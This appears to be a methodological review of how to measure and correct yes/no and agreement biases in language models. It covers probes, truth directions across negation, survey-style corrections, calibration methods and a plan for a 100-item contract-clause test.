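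A judge's error rates sometimes transfer to a new model. *Beyond Consensus* estimated its judges' error rates on feedback from five models and used them to predict the share of valid feedback from a sixth, with an error of 1.2 percentage points. But all six models were doing the same task, and the true share of valid feedback was between 86.5% and 95.4% for each of them. Before reusing a judge's error rates, a researcher should have people label at least some outputs from the new model or data set.

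### Answers that miss what a probe can read

A researcher with access to a model's activations can train a probe instead of asking the model for a verdict. Laubrock compared the two methods in November 2026, using six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their assistant-trained versions. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

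For each text, Laubrock recorded the model's log-odds of "AI" over "human" and calculated d' from how well these values ranked AI texts above human ones. The probes were linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, and Laubrock tested them on texts not used in training. Their median d' was 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d' for the models' own answers was often near zero or negative, such as −1.01 for Qwen3 8B on the newspaper segments after assistant training.

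A classifier using only word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the typical probe, so the probes' success does not show that the models had identified who wrote the texts. The wording differed by writer, and the activations preserved that difference, but the models' answers did not reflect it.

On the same prompt, assistant training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.56. Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. The decline averaged 0.29 across three versions of the prompt, but individual results varied considerably with the wording.

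As in Laubrock's pilot study, a response bias cannot explain the negative values. Suppose a model's log-odds of "AI" are −2 for an AI text and −1 for a human text. A bias toward "AI" might add 3 to both, giving +1 and +2. The model would then call both texts AI, but it would still rate the human text as more AI-like.

Stating a base rate, by contrast, mainly affected the criterion. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to almost every text at either share, so the criterion could not move. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

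The inverted answers may come from cues that are valid in one kind of text but misleading in another. In several models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts, mixed with ordinary training conversations. The model's d' rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages, because it had learned cues from the news texts that were misleading in chats.

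A badly placed threshold does explain some gaps between probes and answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its log-odds of "yes" still tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an area under the curve of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe. Moving the threshold alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage in area was only 0.008. Researchers should therefore check the answer probabilities before concluding that a model has knowledge that only a probe can detect.

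Moving the threshold could not correct the results for every prompt. When the 4-billion-parameter version had to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, its area under the curve fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. It separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but gave them the wrong letters.

### Negated statements

Assistant training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The table gives d' for 748 pairs of true and false statements. The highest measurable d' is 4.54.

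| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus showed a response bias, calling nearly every statement false. Apertus also had a separate problem, leaning more toward "true" for false statements than for true ones. Assistant training largely corrected both models. The two Gemma 3 models also improved, but that comparison is less reliable because their base versions put little probability on either answer word.

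Training data may explain why the two tasks changed in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the data from the first stage of assistant training for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. The search used fixed text patterns, so it could have missed requests worded differently.

Probes can also fail on negation. Laubrock trained one on affirmative statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base version of Apertus, the probe's d' was −1.43, as if its output depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not".

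### "Ends in yes" and "is true"

A probe learns whatever feature best satisfies its training objective, and that feature may not be truth. If every true example in the training data ends in "Yes" and every false one in "No", a probe can classify them all correctly by detecting the last word.

This problem is especially clear when a researcher trains a probe without truth labels. Burns and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave the model each question with both answers attached, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version must be true and the other false, so the probe's probabilities of truth for the two, p(yes) and p(no), should add up to 1. The training minimizes:

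[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But a probe also brings both terms to zero if it gives 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No", regardless of which answer is true.

Burns and colleagues therefore normalized the "Yes" and "No" versions separately. They subtracted each set's average activation from every version in that set, then rescaled both sets. Suppose that along some direction in the activations, ending in "Yes" adds 5 and ending in "No" subtracts 5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. If half the versions in each set are true, the two averages are +5 and −5, and subtracting them leaves only the +1 or −1 for truth.

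| Question | "Yes" version | "No" version |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | +6 → +1 | −6 → −1 |
| Are lizards mammals? | +4 → −1 | −4 → +1 |

Normalization removes only what all the "Yes" versions share. If each text also gives a speaker's opinion, whether the answer matches that opinion changes between the two versions just as truth does, and the probe may learn to detect agreement with the speaker instead of truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also suggests that much of the probe's performance comes from the paired texts and standard statistical methods, and that requiring the two probabilities to add up to one may matter little.

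*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends the normalization. It averages the activations for the two versions of each question, groups questions with similar averages, and normalizes within each group. One version is true and the other false, so truth cancels in the average, and the grouping should separate texts by other features. Suppose an irrelevant phrase in half the questions raises the value of the "Yes" version, and a different phrase in the other half lowers it. The two shifts offset each other in the overall average, so normalizing all the questions together doesn't remove them. Normalizing within each group does, because each shift is constant within its group.

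### Separating truth from polarity

Removing the effect of the last word does not solve the problem of negation. Laubrock used statements from *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that probes trained on one set of simple statements could generalize to others. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes earlier work in which probes failed on negated statements even when the training data included negated statements.

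Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024, using two directions in the activations. One, G, represents truth in general. The other, P, represents truth in a way that reverses with the statement's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from an average for the topic, the activation is:

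τG + τsP

The difference between true and false statements therefore lies along G + P for affirmative statements and along G − P for negated ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) estimates these two differences from facts written in four forms (true and false, affirmative and negated). As in balanced keying, adding the differences isolates G and subtracting them isolates P.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly G + P. If G and P are perpendicular, its ability to separate negated statements is proportional to:

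(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

The probe works on negated statements if G is longer than P, fails if they are equally long, and gets the order backward if P is longer. The last case fits Laubrock's result for the base version of Apertus. After the first stage of assistant training, the same kind of probe had a d' of +3.05 on the negated statements, so G had presumably become longer than P. The change also supports the argument in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that generalization across negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

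Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a researcher use G alone. *Social Priors* (2026) did this in Qwen3-32B with statements about cities, Spanish-English translations, and negations of both. The resulting direction ranked every true statement above every false one, whether affirmative or negated. In 15 models tested with 200 new statements, the area under the curve was between 0.94 and 1.00.

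Even then, a probe needs a threshold to give a yes/no verdict. When the researchers set it so that only 1% of false statements passed, the median model's probe recognized just half of the true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes generalized much less well when checking a statement required even a few extra steps, so a probe that works on simple facts about cities may not work on a longer argument.

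## Which survey corrections carry over to models

Survey researchers correct for acquiescence either by changing the question or by adjusting the score afterwards. They designed these corrections for large samples of people, who get tired, remember their earlier answers and react to an interviewer. A researcher testing a language model often has only one respondent, which can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers. Some corrections therefore work better on models than on people, while others depend on conditions that are absent when testing a model.

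### Questions with no statement to agree with

A survey can ask people whether they agree that their health is excellent, or ask them to rate their health from excellent to bad. Survey researchers call the second question item-specific because its answer options describe the subject being asked about. It contains no statement to agree with, so respondents cannot acquiesce.

Item-specific questions also avoid ambiguity about what disagreement means. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) give the example of "I am generally a happy person". Someone may disagree because they are unhappy, because they are neither happy nor unhappy, or because they are always happy and find "generally" too weak.

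Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. Each respondent answered three questions in one format and, about an hour later, answered them again, usually in another format. The researchers then separated the influences on each answer with two equations:

Y = hT + e

T = vF + mM

The answer, Y, consists of a systematic part, T, and random error, e. The systematic part depends on the person's opinion, F, and on how that person reacts to the format, M. When all variables except the error are standardized, h² is the reliability and v² is the validity. Their product is the quality of the question, the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's opinions. The table gives the average quality of the three questions in each experiment. If an experiment had several agree/disagree versions, the table shows the best one.

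| Subject (number of countries) | Item-specific | Agree/disagree or true/untrue |
|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (14) | 0.21, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.37 |
| The respondent's job (10) | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.58, 0.60 |
| How many immigrants to admit (23) | 0.85, 0.89, 0.88 | 0.48, 0.51, 0.51 |
| Effects of immigration (23) | 0.76, 0.81, 0.76 | 0.44, 0.45, 0.47 |

The one exception was a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, which most patients cannot know.

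The format explains only part of the difference. When some people answered the same item-specific questions about admitting immigrants a second time, the quality fell to 0.76 or 0.77. The agree/disagree versions also came later in the interview, so it is fairer to compare them with these lower figures, which reduces the gap from about 0.37 to 0.26. The content also differed slightly. The item-specific version asked whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the agree/disagree version asked whether it should allow "more", which depends on how many the respondent thinks are already coming.

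Acquiescence may not be the main cause of the remaining gap. In the experiment about jobs, the lower quality came from random error, which a stable tendency to agree would not produce. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, reviewed 20 experiments and found more mixed results. Agree/disagree questions produced more acquiescence in four studies, with no consistent difference in four others. Item-specific questions had higher validity in three studies, with no consistent difference in six. They still recommend item-specific questions for most purposes.

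Item-specific questions give models, like people, no statement to agree with, but a model may still favor high numbers or the last option on the list. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for every personality item, and item-specific wording would not prevent that. Researchers should therefore present each scale in both directions and average the results, as Huang did with ratings of moral dilemmas. Item-specific questions also simplify the task for people, who must answer an agree/disagree question by working out their own view and then deciding whether it is close enough to the statement to count as agreement. This extra step may cause some of their errors, but it is less clear whether models also benefit from removing it.

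### Forced choice between two answers

Survey guidelines also advise against yes/no questions, as Braun notes. A question with two possible answers can instead be asked as a forced choice, such as "Is this clause valid or void?"

In people, a forced choice can replace one bias with another. In a telephone survey with questions about lawyers, self-esteem and anomia (a feeling of social disorder), McClendon (1991) found that acquiescence and a preference for the last option were both common, often on the same question. Holbrook and colleagues suggest in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* that hearing the second option interrupts people's thinking about the first. This explanation does not apply to models, which receive both options as text before they answer, but many models have position preferences anyway. An uncorrected forced choice can fail badly, as when GPT-4o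 answered "Cap" for nearly every clause in Braun's neutral form.

Researchers disagree about how a forced choice affects models' answers about values. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for option order, the answers they had collected looked almost random. But *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which cultural differences grew when models could answer freely. Its own benchmark gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible courses of action. Changes in role, topic, language or sampling temperature could shift the scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. A forced choice may therefore be more useful for comparing models than for measuring how strongly one model holds a value. Even a stable ranking could reflect bias, though, if each model has a different but constant preference for one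 option.

A forced choice can also reduce social desirability bias, which balanced keying leaves in place. Okada and colleagues paired personality statements about different traits that were about equally desirable, so that a model could not make a good impression just by picking the nicer statement. They gave nine models 50 invented personalities to play, and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The instruction to make a good impression significantly shifted scores toward the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait when the models rated single statements, but in only four with the matched pairs.

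Choosing between paired statements recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately than rating statements did. Part of this loss may come from having less data, because the models gave 60 ratings but made only 30 choices.

Such pairs need a special scoring method. If each choice gives a point to one trait, 30 choices always add up to 30 points, so a model can gain on kindness only by losing on another trait. The scores therefore cannot show which of two models is kinder. Okada and colleagues instead estimated how strongly each trait draws a respondent to each statement, and treated a choice as the difference between the two strengths. A forced choice between opposites, such as "valid" and "void", does not have this problem because it measures only one thing.

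### Both forms of a question for the same model

Survey researchers give the two forms of a question to different people because someone who has just answered one form may try to be consistent on the other. Saris and colleagues cite evidence that people need at least 20 minutes between related questions to forget their first answer. With a model, a researcher can ask both forms straight away in separate conversations, as long as no memory feature is on.

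Asking a model both wordings of each question gives more information than a split sample. Suppose a model answers "yes" to both "Is this clause valid?" and "Is this clause void?" for 20 of 100 clauses, and "no" to both for another 15. The two shares of "yes" add up to 105%, so the totals alone suggest only a slight lean toward "yes". The paired answers show that the model contradicted itself on 35 clauses.

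A split sample also supports conclusions about a population of people, whereas repeated questions describe only the model that answered them. Repeating a question does not add respondents, and four answers about one clause are not four independent observations. Didenko and colleagues give the standard formula for this. If a model answers n times per item, and the answers to the same item correlate at ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor of:

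1 + ρ(n − 1)

With four answers per clause and a correlation of 0.9 between them, the design effect is 3.7. Four hundred answers about 100 clauses therefore carry about as much information as 108 independent answers. The researcher should average the answers for each clause and calculate the margin of error from the 100 averages.

### Rotating the answer options

Survey researchers usually randomize the order of the options for each respondent, so position effects cancel in the average over many people. With a model, a researcher can ask every item in every order, which doubles the number of queries when there are two options. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in every position once.

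On a fixed budget, rotating the options usually helps more than repeating the same prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers. At the same cost, its agreement with human judges was 60.9% with repeated sampling alone and 62.5% when half the budget went to swapping the order. The gain for ChatGPT was 3.1 points. These gains are small, but extra repetition also did little in another analysis they cite, where going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

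Rotation cancels a preference for a position, or for a letter that always marks that position, but not a preference for the word "yes".

### Remedies for tired, unmotivated or deferential people

Some survey remedies reduce acquiescence by changing the respondent's state, for example by keeping questionnaires short, encouraging careful thought, or letting people answer in private. These remedies have no clear counterpart for models.

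A model that receives each item in a new conversation has answered no earlier questions, so a shorter questionnaire cannot make it less tired.

The closest equivalent to a person's effort is the amount of reasoning a model produces before it answers, and its effects are inconsistent. Longer reasoning reduced the largest biases in Huang's moral dilemmas but usually strengthened the lean toward "no" in Song and colleagues' factual questions. Warning a model about a bias does not reliably help either. Didenko and colleagues reported that models still favored options in certain positions after being told that the order was random.

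Survey researchers use privacy and less intimidating interviewers to try to reduce deference. For a model, the nearest equivalent is to leave the user's opinion out of the prompt, which prevents sycophancy but not acquiescence. Okada and colleagues showed that models respond to an explicit instruction to make a good impression, but this is not evidence that an ordinary question puts them under social pressure.

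Attention checks carry over in a changed form. Survey researchers use them to find and exclude careless respondents. A researcher studying only one model cannot exclude it without ending the study, but can use questions with obvious answers, such as Kaiser and Enderby's on whether humans are conscious, to check whether the model's other answers mean anything.

### Subtracting each respondent's average answer

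The simplest adjustment to the score is to subtract a respondent's average answer from each of their answers. Someone who tends to agree has a high average, so the subtraction removes the tendency. In the response model from the discussion of balanced keying, θ is the trait, b is the bias, m is the midpoint and p is the share of reverse-keyed items. Ignoring noise, the respondent's average before recoding is:

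m + (1 − 2p)(θ − m) + b

Subtracting this removes b completely, but it also removes part of the trait unless p is one half. After recoding, the average score is:

(θ − m)[1 − (1 − 2p)²]

The person in the earlier example had a trait level 0.2 above the midpoint and a bias of +1.0. Their corrected score is 0.2 with balanced items and 0.168 with three reverse-keyed items out of ten. With no reverse-keyed items, every respondent's corrected score is zero, because the subtraction removes the trait along with the bias.

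The method carries over to a model if the items are balanced and come from a single instrument. An average from one instrument corrects poorly for bias on another, because Meyer and colleagues found that models' biases were more stable within an instrument or type of instrument than between types. The average size of the bias was 0.30 on the personality questionnaire and 0.51 on the risk instruments.

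### A common agreement factor

A factor model separates trait and bias statistically, using the pattern of answers across many respondents. The answer of respondent i to item j is:

x = μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + bᵢ + ε

The term μⱼ is the average answer to the item, and θᵢ is the respondent's trait level relative to the average respondent. The loading λⱼ measures how strongly the item reflects the trait, and is positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones. The bias bᵢ has the same effect on every item, so survey researchers call it a common agreement factor. Saris and colleagues recommend adding a factor for the answer format when a long-running survey must keep its agree/disagree questions to stay comparable with earlier years.

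If all the loadings are +1 or −1, and trait and bias are independent, the covariance between two items with the same keying is the trait variance plus the bias variance. For two items with opposite keying, it is the bias variance minus the trait variance. If these covariances are 0.5 and −0.3, the bias variance is half their sum, 0.1, and the trait variance is half their difference, 0.4. Without reverse-keyed items, the researcher would know only that the two variances add up to 0.5.

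The method also needs many respondents, because covariance can't be computed from a single model. Even 56 models are too few for a precise estimate. For agreeableness, Meyer and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.75 for the correlation between forward and reverse means, so bias could account for anywhere from 71% to 88% of the variation. A full factor model would have to estimate about 60 loadings for each trait, which is more than there are models.

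A researcher could get more respondents by having one model simulate many people, but any shift toward agreement shared by all the simulated people would become part of the item averages, μⱼ. The agreement factor would measure only the differences in bias between them.

A correction with a single agreement factor assumes that the bias affects every item equally. This is plausible for similar items in one questionnaire, but not for a mixed set. In Bhatt and Ivanova's 2025 experiment, when the prompt contained only the question, three of the four model families leaned toward "yes" on one question set and toward "no" on another. A single agreement factor for both sets would have averaged these opposite biases.

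### Bhatt and Ivanova's two calibrations

Calibration is similar to subtracting the average answer, but it adjusts a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Bhatt and Ivanova compared two ways of estimating the amount to subtract.

They tested 16 open models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. Each family supplied two sizes, both with and without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). One question set had 2,100 questions about properties, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", paired with the same question about a trolley. The other had 2,056 questions about short situations, such as "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" Half the correct answers in each set were "yes". The prompt contained either the question alone or an instruction and two worked examples, one for each answer. The measure of bias was:

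Bias = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

The share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes". Zero is the right target only because the sets are balanced, with "yes" the correct answer to half the items. On a test where "yes" is correct for 70% of items, a perfect model would score +0.4.

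The "generic" calibration measures the model's bias toward "yes" or "no" when there is no question. It takes the log-probabilities of both words right after the start-of-text marker and subtracts them from the log-probabilities after each question.

The "specific" calibration estimates the preference from other questions in the same set. Bhatt and Ivanova divided each set into five parts and corrected each part using the other four. The correction term is half the difference between the average log-probabilities:

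c = ½[mean log p(yes) − mean log p(no)]

This c is unrelated to the criterion in signal detection. Suppose the averages are −0.5 for "yes" and −1.5 for "no", so c is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every "yes" value and adding 0.5 to every "no" value makes the averages equal. A question with values of −0.8 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no" then has values of −1.3 and −0.7, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The paper describes adding c for "yes" and subtracting it for "no", but this would double the average gap, so the signs are probably a mistake.

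The table shows how much average bias and accuracy changed, as percentages of their original values. A change of −100% removes the average bias, and a larger reduction reverses it.

| Questions and prompt | Generic: bias | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties, question only | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| Situations, question only | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
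| Properties, with examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| Situations, with examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

The generic calibration overshot in three of the four conditions, and in the last of those three it left an opposite bias slightly larger than the original. The specific calibration removed 91–106% of the average bias and raised average accuracy in every condition. The remaining bias was also consistently close to zero in individual models, so the averages were not hiding large opposite biases that cancelled out.

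The instruction-tuned models were already less biased on average, and the worked examples reduced bias in every family except MPT. MPT was also the only family whose accuracy fell after the specific calibration, on the property questions without examples.

A model's preference in an empty context is apparently a poor guide to its preference after a real question. Other supposedly neutral inputs have a similar problem. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether one text follows from another. Replacing both texts with "N/A" makes them identical, so the model leans toward saying that one follows from the other. Batch calibration therefore estimates the preference from a batch of real, unlabeled items.

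### What calibration needs

In 2026, Bhatt and Ivanova tested a similar correction, RBCorr, on twelve other open models. About 100 questions, split equally among the possible correct answers, were usually enough to estimate the correction. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning. Contextual calibration, also in the table, uses inputs such as "N/A".

| Yes/no questions | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
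|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Properties of things | 79.0% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Described situations | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

For the instruction-tuned version, RBCorr added 5.8 points on arithmetic and at most 2.1 on the other sets. *Beyond Performance* (2024) also found that existing calibrations gave instruction-tuned models no meaningful gains. Its own method worked better. It removes each worked example from the prompt in turn, asks the model about that example, and uses the average answer probabilities to estimate the model's bias, so the prompt must contain enough examples. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found strong biases in recent models and suggests that calibration might still help with them.

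These methods need a known base rate because they make the average preference for "yes" and "no" equal, which is right only if half the correct answers are "yes". Suppose an unbiased model's log-odds of "yes" average +2 on yes items and −2 on no items, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. It answers 84% correctly. If 80% of the calibration items are yes items, its average log-odds are +1.2, and subtracting this as if it were bias lowers accuracy to 71% on a test with the same mix. With equal numbers of yes and no items in the calibration set, the average would be zero and the answers would not change. The researcher therefore needs correct labels for the calibration items, though not for the rest of the test. Batch calibration uses no labels, but it also assumes that half the correct answers are "yes".

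A correction also has to come from the same model, question set and prompt it is applied to. Bhatt and Ivanova tested corrections under other conditions, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. Transfers succeeded 22% of the time between question sets, and 10% of the time between models or between prompts. This standard is strict, because chance can decide whether 80% of a tiny gain survives. But on average, corrections from another model or prompt slightly increased the bias.

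Even a successful calibration only moves the threshold. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examined 298 cases in which a model had collapsed onto one answer. Batch calibration restored the balance between answers in all of them but accuracy in only 207.

Finally, calibration requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating them from repeated answers at a high temperature, but expect this to be less precise. If the researcher can adjust the probability of an answer token, a constant adjustment is another option. Dong and colleagues found that a constant chosen from fifty labeled examples worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. If only text is available, the researcher can still use labeled items and the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct a total, but not individual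 answers.

### Choosing a correction

The table rates each correction for use with a model.

| Correction | Does it carry over? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific question | With changes | Run the scale in both directions |
| Forced choice | With changes | Use both orders, and switch any labels |
| Two forms of a question | With changes | Ask one model both forms in new conversations |
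| Rotated options | Yes | Use every rotation for every item |
| Balanced keying | Yes | Cancels only a bias that is constant across the items |
| Attention checks | With changes | Use questions with known answers to judge the results |
| Shorter questionnaires, incentives | No | The model has no fatigue or motivation to manage |
| Privacy, a different interviewer | No | Removing the user's opinion addresses sycophancy instead |
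| Subtracting the average answer | With changes | Use one balanced instrument, or log-probabilities for yes/no answers |
| Common agreement factor | With changes | Needs a large panel of models and cannot correct just one |

### A plan for a 100-item yes/no test

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model judges whether contract clauses are valid.

1. Choose 50 valid and 50 void clauses, leaving out any that are only partly valid.
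2. Ask both "Is this clause valid?" and "Is this clause void?" about each clause. Print the options as "Yes or No" in one version and "No or Yes" in the other. This makes 400 prompts.
3. Run every prompt in a new conversation, in random order and within a short period, in case the service changes. Save the token probabilities if they are available, and count unusable replies separately.
4. Calculate the share of "yes" answers for each question and printed order, then the accuracy on yes items and no items.
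5. Average the four results for each clause before calculating a margin of error.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to each of two opposite questions 70% of the time when "Yes" is listed first and 60% of the time when "No" is listed first. A consistent model's "yes" rates for the two questions would add up to 100%, so this model's total is 40 points too high when "Yes" comes first and 20 points too high when "No" does. By Huang's equations, 30 points come from a pull toward the word "yes" or toward affirming what the question proposes, and position adds 10 points when "Yes" comes first and subtracts 10 when "No" does. To tell whether the pull is toward the word or toward affirming, the researcher would repeat the test with letters as the answers, with each letter meaning "yes" equally often.

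Suppose also that the model answers "yes" to 90% of yes items and 40% of no items, averaged over all versions. Its accuracy is 75%, with a margin of error of at most 8.5 percentage points. Treating the 400 answers as independent would wrongly halve that margin. Sensitivity (d') is about 1.5, and the criterion is about −0.5, where a negative value means a lean toward "yes".

The researcher can use token probabilities to estimate a correction from 40 valid and 40 void clauses, apply it to the other 20, and repeat until every clause has been held out. Each of the four prompt versions needs its own correction. If the corrections remove the bias without changing the sensitivity, accuracy should rise to about 78%.
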